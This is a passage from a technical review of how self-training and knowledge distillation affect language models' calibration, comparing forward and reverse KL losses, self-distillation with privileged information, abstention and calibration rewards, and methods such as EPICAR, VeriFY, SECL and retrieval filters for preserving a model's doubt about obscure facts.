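The teacher's student was right only slightly more often than the 20% it would get by guessing, yet its average confidence was 48%. It was still less overconfident than the teacher, probably because it could rarely predict which option the teacher favoured on a particular problem. Such a student learns an average of the teacher's answers to many problems, which spreads probability more evenly across the options than the individual answers do.

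The probe's student had a much smaller error, but the comparison doesn't show that the hidden states alone were responsible. Brown and Russell trained the probe on correct answers, and both students also had 30% of their training weight on correct answers. A loop without an answer key could not copy this setup. They also tested a probe that needs no labels, and its student reached 28.5% accuracy, but they report confidence only for the labelled one. Mean confidence can match accuracy when errors in opposite directions cancel, so these figures are weaker evidence than ECE.

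Accuracy improved less, and less consistently, than calibration. On two of the four tests, a student trained on the correct answers alone did better than the probe's student.

A simpler method is to soften the teacher's probabilities with temperature scaling before distilling. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this on image classifiers. Across 17 teachers, the teacher's calibration error explained about 90% of the variation in student accuracy for two kinds of student, while the teacher's own accuracy explained 68% and 56%. Softening the teacher raised student accuracy by up to one percentage point with standard distillation between similar networks. But the experiment tracked the student's accuracy, so it gives little evidence about whether the student's own confidence improved.

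*Trust the Uncertain Teacher* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that softening cannot restore doubt that the teacher no longer represents. If an overconfident teacher gives the three years 98%, 1% and 1%, a suitable temperature can soften this to 50%, 25% and 25%, but no temperature can recover the original 30% and 20%.

They therefore retrain the teacher to spread its probability more widely on examples that are hard for it or that it gets wrong, and they correct its errors during distillation. If the teacher gives a wrong class 60% and the right class 20%, their default settings move 28 points from the wrong class to the right one, leaving 32% and 48%. The smaller of their two students averaged 92.5% accuracy over five classification tests, against 91.6% for the next best method. Both steps require the right labels. They used small BERT classifiers.

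A teacher can also favour the wrong answer. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per question from Qwen3-1.7B and compared the distillation loss on right and wrong ones. On SuperGPQA, a test of specialised knowledge, the wrong answer had the lower loss on 60% of questions with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, 62% with a 14-billion one and 66% with a 32-billion one. On everyday reasoning questions, the share fell from 37% to 32% as teacher size increased. Larger teachers therefore guided the student somewhat better on everyday questions but worse on specialised ones.

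### When the student resists correction

Distillation might also repair a student that self-training has already made overconfident. How quickly it does so depends on how the loss compares the two models. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the two usual choices are

forward KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

reverse KL = Σ q × ln(q / p)

where the sums run over all possible tokens. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. Forward KL gives the same training as the soft-target loss above. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so tokens that the student considers unlikely count for little.

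Suppose self-training has left a student with 98%, 1% and 1% on the three years, while the teacher still has 50%, 30% and 20%. Forward KL pushes the score for 1923 down with a strength of 0.48, compared with 0.08 for reverse KL. The student would eventually reach the teacher's probabilities with either one, but at the same learning rate it would start out about six times more slowly with reverse KL.

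This matters because reverse KL is common in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. The advantage of this method is that it trains the student on the kinds of mistakes it makes. But *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard version barely changes tokens about which the student is already confident, even when the teacher gives them a much lower probability. The paper's alternative directly compares the two models' probabilities for the token the student wrote, which restores much of the missing correction. If self-training has made the student nearly certain of an invented date, the standard version would leave it almost unchanged.

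Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, vary the loss with the models' confidence, an approach called confidence-gated distillation. They measure confidence as

c(p) = 1 − H(p) / ln V

where H is entropy and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In the simpler version, the student trains with forward KL if the teacher is at least as confident as the student, and with reverse KL otherwise. A second rule skips a batch altogether when the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student unusually certain. It judges uncertainty by how much a model's predictions change when random parts of the network are switched off.

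The reasoning is that an uncertain teacher may be inventing its answer, so a student whose own answer is more reliable should not be trained on it. In one test with a three-billion-parameter student, training on the teacher's output gave a median improvement of 4% where the teacher was confident and 0.5% where it was uncertain.

Across five pairs of models, the gated loss had the highest average text overlap with reference answers on four, and the highest factuality score from a judge model on three. For the three-billion-parameter student, a fixed loss did slightly better on both measures. Sengupta and colleagues describe the advantage as robustness, because each fixed loss did clearly worse on at least one pair. These scores don't measure whether the student's confidence matches its accuracy. Their calibration proof is about the student's entropy approaching the teacher's, which helps only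 if the teacher's entropy is appropriate.

The gate could do harm after self-training because it protects a student's confidence without checking whether that confidence is justified. If the student is 98% confident in an invented year and the teacher's confidence is only 50%, the gate would select reverse KL, which gives a much weaker correction, or skip the batch. The paper's analysis also shows that a smoother version of the gate can push the student to become more confident when the teacher is less certain.

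### A teacher that has seen the answer

Some distillation methods replace the larger teacher with a copy of the student that has extra material in its prompt, such as a worked solution or feedback from a checker. The student sees only the question and learns to imitate what the better-informed copy would write. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that this teaches the student a certainty it cannot justify.

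They begin with the quantity that the student's confidence ought to match. For a question x, let μ(x) be the probability that the student answers correctly without help, and let μ_T(x, z) be the same probability for the teacher, which also sees the extra material z. If the material helps on average, then

E[μ_T(x, z) − μ(x)] > 0

so the teacher's success rate is too high a target for the student's confidence. Suppose that a student solves a problem 40% of the time and the teacher, with the solution in front of it, solves it 95% of the time. The teacher writes "Confidence: 1.0" after its answer, and the student learns to write the same, although it won't have the solution when a user asks the question.

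Zhang and colleagues also point out that extra information makes the teacher's answers less varied on average. They conclude that imitating these answers forces the student's probabilities to become too sharp, but this does not always follow. Models trained only to predict text can be well calibrated, even though each training target is the single token that actually came next, which is as certain as a target can be. Certain targets do not harm calibration if they vary across questions that the student cannot tell apart and the loss averages them properly.

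The choice between forward and reverse KL matters here as well. In a group of questions that the student cannot tell apart, the right year might be 1923 in 50% of cases, 1911 in 30% and 1931 in 20%. A teacher given the answer assigns 98% probability to the right year and 1% to each of the other two. The table shows the probabilities the student would settle on under each divergence.

| Loss | 1923 | 1911 | 1931 |
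|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 49.5% | 30.1% | 20.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.5% | 24.2% | 15.3% |

Forward KL averages the teacher's probabilities, so the result is close to the true shares. Reverse KL averages their logarithms, which favours the most common answer. If the teacher instead gave the right year 99.8%, a student would still put about 50% on 1923 under forward KL, but 73% under reverse KL. The methods that Zhang and colleagues examined use reverse KL, so their concern about sharper probabilities holds for them.

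Stated confidence is simpler. The teacher writes a confidence near 1.0 whichever year is right, so there is no variation to average, and the student learns to state near-certainty every time under either loss.

To test this, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B on science questions and on tasks that require choosing and using software tools. They asked the models to state their confidence after each answer. The table gives the results for self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), one of the two existing methods they tested.

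| Model and task | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7% → 97.2% | 31.0% → 49.1% | 58.7 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1% → 99.6% | 64.7% → 67.6% | 32.4 → 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1% → 88.2% | 33.8% → 45.2% | 49.3 → 43.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 91.1% → 98.1% | 54.4% → 67.6% | 36.7 → 30.5 |

Confidence rose in every case, as the argument predicts. Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, shrank in all eight comparisons across both methods, according to Zhang and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it grew. On science questions, Qwen3-8B became 7.5 points more confident and 18.1 points more accurate, so its overconfidence fell by 10.6 points. The second method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), raised its science accuracy to 80.6% and reduced its overconfidence to 12.9 points.

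The way confidence ranked the answers is better evidence of damage. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen3-8B on tool tasks, this fell from 0.396 to 0.085 after SDFT. The model had started to state nearly the same confidence for everything, so users had little basis for deciding which answers to distrust. Olmo, however, improved from 0.351 to 0.503 on the same tasks.

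Zhang and colleagues' remedy still trains the student to imitate the teacher's answer, but replaces the stated confidence with the share of the student's own samples that were right, measured over about eight samples. With this change to SDFT, Qwen3-8B stated 69.9% confidence on tool tasks and was right 70.6% of the time. On science, the correction went too far and left the model underconfident, with 38.2% confidence and 50.0% accuracy. Counting right samples requires a verifier. For tasks without one, they propose estimating confidence from how consistently the answers agree, anchored to the teacher, but the accuracy of that estimate is limited by what the teacher knows.

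Increasing model size did not by itself prevent overconfidence. After standard SDFT, stated confidence was close to 100% for all the Qwen3 models, which ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

In these experiments, a large rise in accuracy hid the effect of rising confidence. Accuracy doesn't always rise, however. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tracked self-distillation with extra information on five sets of competition mathematics problems. In one mode, the model's average accuracy started at 16.1% and stayed between 13.9% and 15.4% at every later checkpoint. In another, it started at 60.4% and hardly changed. If confidence rises while accuracy stays flat, all of the added confidence is overconfidence. This could easily happen with obscure facts that a small student fails to retain.

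### A teacher that knows more than the student

A larger teacher with a fact in its parameters is in much the same position as a small teacher with the fact in its prompt. Its confident answers can be justified, but the student may learn the confidence without the fact. Training on correct answers that are unfamiliar to the student can teach it to guess, and a knowledgeable teacher supplies many such answers.

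Soft targets protect against only part of this. Suppose the teacher has learned the birth years of many minor officials, but the student cannot learn them individually. Forward KL then leads the student to the same kind of blind guess as fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, with its probability spread over many years. That spread could be well calibrated, but a user would see only "1923." with no sign of doubt, because the student was trained on a teacher that has learned every year and so never outputs "I'm not sure". A smaller teacher that had not learned the years, and did output "I'm not sure", could be a better teacher for this student.

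*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is the closest direct test of what such a teacher passes on. The facts were random tables that assign a digit to each pair of digits, so a model could answer only by remembering the entries. Tang and Yang taught a student 20 tables and gave one teacher five more. Another teacher knew only the original 20 but had learned to combine them in branching calculations that the student could not do. They then used each teacher to train a copy of the student by on-policy distillation with reverse KL. They ran the experiment on four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

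The students learned the skill well but mostly did not learn the facts. On kinds of branching calculation that neither teacher nor student had seen in training, the students' average accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 0.7% for students of an unimproved teacher. Students of the better-informed teacher correctly answered 13.1% of single questions about the new tables and 0.5% of questions that required several of them in a row. Similarly, on real benchmarks, students gained 6.5 points in competition mathematics and none in recalling recent facts.

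Reverse KL appears to be the main cause. When Tang and Yang used forward KL instead, much of the factual knowledge transferred to the student, whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. This fits the reverse KL formula, which weights each entry by the student's own probability, so a student that gives the right entry almost no probability gets almost no push towards it.

These results are worrying for a student model asked about little-known people, because it could learn to structure an answer as well as its teacher while still lacking the facts to fill it. But Tang and Yang report accuracy, and every question in their synthetic tests had to be answered in digits, so the student never had a reason to abstain. The experiment doesn't show whether distillation made the student guess more often or more confidently.

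Forward KL has its own difficulty with facts that the teacher predicts with only partial confidence. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) compared distillation from a seven-billion-parameter teacher with training on the actual text. On the facts where the teacher's predictions were least certain, distillation with either loss pushed the student toward the right token only about half as strongly as the text did, and students recalled fewer of these facts. Early in training, forward KL had an advantage on the facts that the teacher predicted confidently. Later, the student had already learned most of those, and the facts it had left to learn were mainly ones where the teacher was uncertain.

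Learning a fact conflicts with preserving uncertainty about it. If reliable text gives the right year, a teacher that assigns that year 30% probability lowers the probability the student learns to give it. Without reliable text, the student would have only its own guess to learn from, and the teacher's 30% may be the best information available.

A teacher could also show a student when to commit to an answer. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) has the student write an estimate of how reliable its claims are before it gives a final answer. Because smaller models often struggle to estimate reliability, a stronger teacher corrects both the estimates and the choice of what to assert. But the two models' knowledge still differs, so a date that the teacher rightly rates as reliable may be a lucky guess by the student, and the teacher's approval would reinforce it. Giving the teacher a record of how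 often the student gets such dates right would reduce this risk, but would again require a way to check them.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a teacher that knows more makes a student guess more. Such a test would train copies of the same student on answers to the same prompts from teachers with different amounts of knowledge, then count invented details and measure confidence on facts the student had not learned. For now, the evidence for this danger comes from experiments with human-written and reference answers.

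### The same student with and without a larger teacher

A few studies come close to comparing self-training with a larger teacher. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model to concentrate its probability on its more likely answers. One run used the model's own probabilities as the target, and another used those of a seven-billion-parameter model. Both ran for 300 steps with otherwise identical settings. Accuracy on two benchmarks rose by 10.1 and 15.4 points when the model was its own teacher, and by 8.5 and 9.8 points when the larger model was the teacher.

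The paper suggests that part of the training with the larger teacher went into closing the gap between the two models. It compares only their accuracy. Since the method deliberately sharpens the student, the version with the larger accuracy gain could easily be the more overconfident one.

*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how well each teacher's corrections aligned with tokens that lead to right answers. For Qwen3-0.6B, alignment was two to three times better with a self-teacher, a copy of the student that had seen a correct solution, than with larger external teachers. For Qwen3-1.7B, the external teachers were competitive. The paper's explanation is that a very small student cannot absorb reasoning that differs too much from its own. Alignment was low throughout, at about 0.05 or less for the self-teachers, and the margins of error were often as large as the values. A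 self-teacher also needs an answer key and may pass on unjustified certainty.

Zhang and colleagues compared calibration on the same students and tasks, but without a larger teacher. They trained the two models with either reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own right answers or SDPO, the stronger of their two self-distillation methods. ECE was lower with self-distillation in three of four cases. On science questions, it was 0.157 against 0.169 for Qwen3-8B and 0.286 against 0.353 for Olmo. On tool tasks, Olmo's ECE was higher with self-distillation, at 0.314 against 0.286. Both methods relied on outside evidence about which answers were right, so the comparison does not cover a loop that trains on unchecked guesses.

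A student may not need a larger teacher if it is better at judging answers than at giving them. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) trained four small models, without labels, to match their confidence to their own judgements of their answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 56% to 78%, and accuracy stayed about the same. The method depends on this gap between judging and answering. Song and colleagues found almost no such gap on factual questions, but they measured whether judgement improved accuracy. Judgements too weak to improve accuracy can still be better calibrated than the model's original confidence.

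None of these studies compares the calibration of a small model trained on its own accepted outputs with that of the same model trained by a larger teacher on the same prompts. The table therefore combines results from different models and tasks with inferences from those results. "Safer" refers only to calibration.

| Condition | Safer choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's probabilities are available and match its accuracy on similar questions | Larger teacher with soft targets | Busbridge and colleagues, for next tokens in web text |
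| Only the teacher's top answers are available | Neither is clearly safer; several sampled answers per question would keep more doubt | Busbridge and colleagues, and the arithmetic of the loss |
| The teacher is overconfident | Larger teacher only after correcting its confidence against known answers | Brown and Russell, for multiple-choice algebra |
| The teacher sees the answer | Neither, unless the student's confidence has a separate target based on its own success rate | Zhang and colleagues, for stated confidence |
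| The student is already confident in wrong answers | Larger teacher with forward KL | Inference from Cao and colleagues and Tang and Yang, who did not test this case |
| The teacher knows many facts that the student cannot learn | Self-training on claims the student knows, with refusals elsewhere | Inference from fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts; no direct test |
| The student judges its answers better than it gives them | Self-training on its own judgements of confidence | *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, for four small models |
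| The student knows little, and its filter prefers definite answers | Larger teacher that admits doubt, or no further training | Inference from the filter's effect on hedges; no direct comparison |

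## Ways to preserve doubt during self-training

Developers can preserve a model's uncertainty without a larger teacher model, but most methods that work require known correct answers to at least some of the training questions. Training for only one pass over the data and rescaling the model's confidence scores both limit overconfidence without adding information to self-training. Other methods add something missing from the accepted answers, such as a record of which answers were wrong, a reward for abstaining, the model's own evaluation of its answers, or text from an outside source.

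### Labels for rejected answers

EPICAR, which Yeom and colleagues published in January 2026, uses the wrong answers that plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards. In each of three rounds, the model writes solutions to every problem, and these are checked against an answer key. The model is trained to write only the right solutions. It is also trained to judge all of them, right and wrong, by answering "yes" or "no" when shown a problem and an attempt and asked whether the attempt is correct.

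For comparison, Yeom and colleagues trained the same models with STaR, which keeps only the correct solutions. The table gives the results on the MATH problems.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after STaR | ECE after EPICAR | AUROC before | AUROC after EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.555 | 0.568 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.595 |
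| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.727 | 0.797 |

STaR's effect on calibration was uneven, although Yeom and colleagues describe it as consistently harmful. ECE nearly tripled in Qwen3-4B and rose slightly in Qwen3-1.7B, but it fell in Qwen3-8B and barely changed in the Llama models. On the easier GSM8K problems, STaR reduced Qwen3-4B's ECE from 0.364 to 0.099. Before STaR, the model got 85% of those problems right, so most of its calibration error must have been underconfidence. A general rise in confidence would explain both of Qwen3-4B's results, because it would bring confidence closer to accuracy on easy problems and push it too high on hard ones.

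EPICAR gave a lower ECE than STaR in the four larger models but a higher one in the two smallest. In Qwen3-1.7B, it greatly improved the ranking of answers but nearly tripled the original ECE. The same model had an ECE of 0.671 on GSM8K. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.21 of that, because only 21% of its answers were wrong. Its ECEs on MATH and GSM8K would both fit a model that gives its answers about a 12% chance of being right on average, so EPICAR may have made this model underconfident. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE on MATH to 0.079, which suggests that much of the miscalibration was easy to correct.

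Llama 3 1B solved about 3% of the MATH problems, yet it remained confident in nearly all its wrong solutions. Yeom and colleagues suggest that such a model produces too few right solutions to learn how they differ from wrong ones. A small model asked about little-known people could likewise produce too few right answers to learn from.

A similar method has worked on recalled facts. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on seven benchmarks, including TriviaQA. For trivia and mathematics, they trained it on its own correct answers. They also added questions asking whether a given answer was correct. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.050 and AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908, while accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5%. Reinforcement learning on the same data reduced ECE only to 0.191. The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so the model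 may have partly learned how often it is right about this kind of trivia.

Both methods need correct answers. If a grader supplied the labels instead, the model would learn to predict the grader's verdict. In the earlier birth-year example, the model would learn from an answer key to say "yes" with a probability of about 12.5%, the share of its years that were right, but with the grader's labels it would learn a probability of about 76%.

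### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for abstaining. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a right answer 1 point, an abstention c points and a wrong answer 0 points, with c between 0 and 1. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is greater than c, which is the same rule that a penalty for wrong guesses produces.

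Training a model to maximise the average of these rewards is the obvious approach, but it often fails. In a maze where the agent could try for a goal or walk to a nearby safe square, a standard algorithm gave up on the goal when the safe square was worth 0.3 or more, and stopped using the safe square when it was worth 0.1. Qwen3-1.7B likewise abstained on every mathematics training problem when c was 0.4.

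The collapse happens because early in training, when the model is usually wrong, abstaining pays better on most questions. As abstention approaches 100%, attempts become so rare that they hardly affect training any more. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise

J = (1 − c) × ln p_S + c × ln(1 − p_E)

where p_S is the probability of a right answer and p_E the probability of a wrong one. The logarithm of p_S falls without limit as right answers disappear, so the push to recover them stays strong. Take a model that abstains 98% of the time and gives right and wrong answers 1% of the time each. With c at 0.4, the new objective raises the score for a right answer about 100 times as strongly as the average reward does.

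The drawback of this stability is that the model still sometimes answers when maximising the average reward would have it abstain every time. If a share p of its answers to a question would be right, and p is below c, J is highest when the model answers in a share (1 − c) / (1 − p) of its samples. With c at 0.8 and p at 12.5%, as in the birth-year example, it would name a year in about 23% of its samples, and 20 out of every 100 samples would be wrong. In practice, the model may abstain more than the formula implies, because training responds to a right answer only when one appears among the samples.

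Rewarding abstention also requires that some samples abstain. If the model names a wrong year in every sample, they all get zero reward and training has no reason to favor any of them. This is likely after self-training with a filter that favors definite answers. Once hedges have fallen to 0.5% of answers, a batch of 32 samples has only about a 15% chance of containing one. Abstention rewards should therefore work better before this kind of self-training than after it.

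Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They trained each model for five values of c at once, using prompt instructions such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" for the highest. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the larger model gave wrong answers to 79.1% of problems under the boldest instruction and 8.9% under the most cautious one. The share of right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. Since the model got at most 20.9% of problems right under the boldest instruction, this was a drop of at least one in seven right answers. About a third or more of the answers it gave under the most cautious instruction were still wrong.

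Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable or underspecified questions from fields such as history, geography and medicine, the model's score for abstaining at the right times rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. The general chat model of the same size scored 0.590. This fits the earlier evidence that habits of answering learned in fine-tuning extend beyond the training questions. But unlike a question about a notary's birth year, an unanswerable question often contains signs that something is missing.

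The method needs an answer key. If the grader accepted right and wrong years at similar rates, only a narrow range of values for c would work, as with the penalty for wrong guesses.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and silence, a model can answer and state how likely it is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proposed a reward for this, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If the model states a confidence q, the reward is

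r = y − (y − q)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest at q = p, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. At p = 12.5%, stating 90% earns −0.585 on average, while stating 12.5% earns about 0.016. The model can still name its best guess, and a developer can later withhold answers below any chosen confidence. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* credits RLCR with reducing calibration error by up to 90% on the kinds of task used in training.

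Arora and colleagues report less favourable results, though they tested RLCR as a rival to their own method. With the four-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME peaked after about 400 steps and then declined, while the model's confidence kept improving. The 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up using only the confidence values 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on the training problems. When the researchers withheld low-confidence answers, RLCR gave fewer correct answers than the abstention reward at the same error rate.

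The reward may be one reason. A model that states its true chance of being right, p, receives an average reward of p². Improving from 10% to 20% on a hard problem therefore adds only 0.03 points, compared with 0.10 under ordinary scoring, so the model has less incentive to get better at hard problems than to report failure accurately. Arora and colleagues did not test this explanation. RLCR also needs an answer key, because y records whether the answer was true.

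### Training a model to check its facts

A prompted model checks its own facts poorly, but training may improve this. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, presented such a method in February 2026 under the name VeriFY. They built a worked example for each of about 87,600 TriviaQA training questions in five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, writes a second question that approaches the same fact differently, for instance by rephrasing it or asking about a consequence.
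3. The small model answers the second question without seeing its first answer.
4. It then answers the original question again, this time with the second question and answer in the prompt.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise with an abstention.

After fine-tuning on these examples, the small model writes all the steps itself. TriviaQA's reference answers determine which examples to keep and which answers within them are false. Training skips the false answers, so the model sees them in the text but doesn't practise writing them. The second question has no reference answer, so two larger models decide whether the reply is true. VeriFY therefore relies on larger models for questions and judgements, but not for the answers that the small model learns to give.

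The table compares VeriFY with knowledge probing, a simpler method that trains a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong. It shows the percentage of TriviaQA test questions that each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer. The VeriFY figures are for the version that skips only the false answers.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
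| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 58.5 | 40.8 | 0.7 |
| | Knowledge probing | 46.6 | 13.2 | 40.3 |
| | VeriFY | 54.4 | 17.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Original | 55.5 | 40.5 | 4.0 |
| | Knowledge probing | 33.5 | 5.7 | 60.8 |
| | VeriFY | 50.0 | 13.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 63.5 | 21.4 | 15.2 |
| | Knowledge probing | 54.3 | 11.4 | 34.3 |
| | VeriFY | 62.3 | 12.4 | 25.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Original | 57.1 | 42.8 | 0.1 |
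| | Knowledge probing | 41.1 | 8.1 | 50.8 |
| | VeriFY | 52.5 | 14.1 | 33.3 |

VeriFY removed between 42% and 67% of the wrong answers and at most 10% of the right ones. Knowledge probing removed more wrong answers in every model, but it also removed far more right ones. It could still be the better choice for selecting training data in a self-training loop, where a false date does more harm than a missing one.

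The gains were smaller on other question sets. The share of Gemma 2 2B's answers that were correct rose from 40.4% to 49.6% on Natural Questions and from 31.4% to 42.4% on HotpotQA, so more than half of the answers it still gave on each test were wrong.

VeriFY also misses invented details that a model repeats consistently. Altinisik and colleagues kept an example only if the first answer was right and the second agreed with it, or the first was wrong and the second disagreed. A model that wrongly answers 1923 both times therefore adds nothing to the training data. Because the data contains no stable answers that are false, the model learns to treat stability as a sign of truth. That sign is reliable enough to remove many errors from trivia answers, but it becomes less reliable under self-training, which makes a model's errors more stable.

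Altinisik and colleagues' reason for skipping false answers, that training on them reinforces invented facts, is also less clear than the paper suggests. In three of the four small models, the version that skipped nothing gave fewer wrong answers because it abstained more often. That version of Gemma 3 4B, for example, gave wrong answers to only 6.7% of the questions, but it also got only 44.1% right.

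The abstentions in a student model's training examples apparently have to mark the limits of the student's own knowledge, as the experiments by Becker and colleagues also suggested. Gemma 2 2B abstained on about a quarter of the questions after training on its own examples, but on only 4.3% after training on examples from the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which knows more. When the examples came from Qwen2.5 3B, which knows about as much trivia as Gemma 2 2B, the student abstained on 4.1%.

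### Correcting stated confidence without labels

SECL, the method in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, is the only one here that substantially changes confidence without using known correct answers in training. It relies on a difference between two measures of confidence. A model may state 90% confidence in an answer, yet assign a much lower probability to "True" when asked whether that answer is correct.

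Models tend to affirm whatever answer they see, so SECL compares the answer with alternatives. These are the other options in a multiple-choice question, or four answers that the model generates if the question is open-ended. For example, a model might put a 90% probability on 1923 being correct, but also 85% on 1911 and 80% on each of three other years. Dividing 1923's 90% by the total for all five years reduces it to about 22%.

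Training then moves the stated confidence towards this lower figure in small steps. Each target is halfway to the lower figure but never more than 7.5 percentage points from the stated one, so a stated 90% first becomes 82.5%. SECL skips answers where the two measures already roughly agree, and it trains only in bursts of 50 questions when the kind of question seems to have changed. The original model always makes the judgements. A self-training loop could also keep the original model as judge, because a model trained on its own guesses may judge them more favourably.

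The experiments used 2,000 questions from four benchmarks, three of them multiple-choice. Training used 6% to 26% of the questions, depending on the model.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 |
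| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 |

ECE fell by more than half in every model, although none became noticeably more accurate. A model can become better calibrated without learning the missing facts, because it only needs a rough estimate of how often its answers to a given kind of question are right. For example, a model that gets one in eight obscure birth years right would have almost no calibration error on them if it stated 12.5% confidence for each.

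SECL did less well at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is necessary for identifying the particular years that are wrong. AUROC fell in three of the four models. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama 3.2 3B's judgements separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.818. After training, its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.454, slightly worse than chance, although ECE had fallen from 0.372 to 0.068. A developer who wants to filter training data would do better to use the judgements directly, though this requires several extra calculations per answer.

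The improvement also depended on the order of the questions. When the experimenters reversed the benchmarks, ECE fell by between 16% and 60%. They had also chosen four models whose judgements were better calibrated than their stated confidence. In Qwen2.5 3B, the judgements were no better calibrated than the stated confidence, and SECL brought no improvement.

A poor training signal can worsen calibration. When the experimenters trained Llama 3.2 3B towards the share of ten samples that agreed, instead of its judgements, ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.432. They attribute the rise to overconfidence in the agreement rates. But in their own results, those rates had an ECE of only 0.093 when used directly as confidence, so something in the training must have increased the error. Without labels, a developer running the loop couldn't detect this increase.

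### Checks against outside text

Searching for documents can give the model facts it lacks. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-4B answered 54.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly from memory and 72.7% with up to five retrieved documents in the prompt. Even with the documents, more than a quarter of its answers were wrong, because the documents sometimes lacked the answer and the model did not always use them well.

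Retrieval takes time, so Xie and colleagues also tried searching only when the model gave a low probability to "yes" after being asked whether its answer was correct. With a threshold of 90%, the original model still searched for only 31% of the questions and gained 10.6 percentage points, compared with 17.8 when it always searched. The other seven points came from questions where it was at least 90% confident. After the fine-tuning that improved its calibration, the model gained 18.8 of a possible 19.8 points by searching for 58% of the questions, with a threshold of 70%. A model that has become certain of its invented details is therefore the least likely to look them up, so a self-training loop should include a search for every answer before keeping it.

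In self-training, retrieval could work as a filter that accepts a date only if a document supports it. This requires documents that cover the subject, but no prepared answer key. The share of accepted dates that are wrong depends on the model as well as the filter. Suppose the filter accepts 90% of right years and 5% of wrong ones. If the model gives the right year in 10% of its samples and a wrong one in 70%, then 28% of the accepted years are wrong. If it gives the right year in 1% and a wrong one in 79%, then 81% of the accepted years are wrong.

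Further rounds would remove most of the filter's random mistakes, but repeated mistakes can persist. For example, a search that returns a page about a namesake born in 1923 will probably return it in every round, and training will then reinforce the wrong birth year. Long answers are also harder to check than single dates. Even with the external filter in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, at least 30% of each trained model's claims about new subjects lacked support.

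Replacing a wrong date with the one in the document would make the training data more accurate, but it would also add facts the model hasn't learned, which can teach it to guess. Selecting among the model's own answers mostly avoids this. The developer still has to decide what to do when the search finds nothing, as will often happen for a minor official. Accepting the answer would let through the inventions that are hardest to check, while dropping the question wouldn't teach the model about its limits. Training it to answer "I don't know" would preserve some doubt, but the model would occasionally abstain when it had the fact right.
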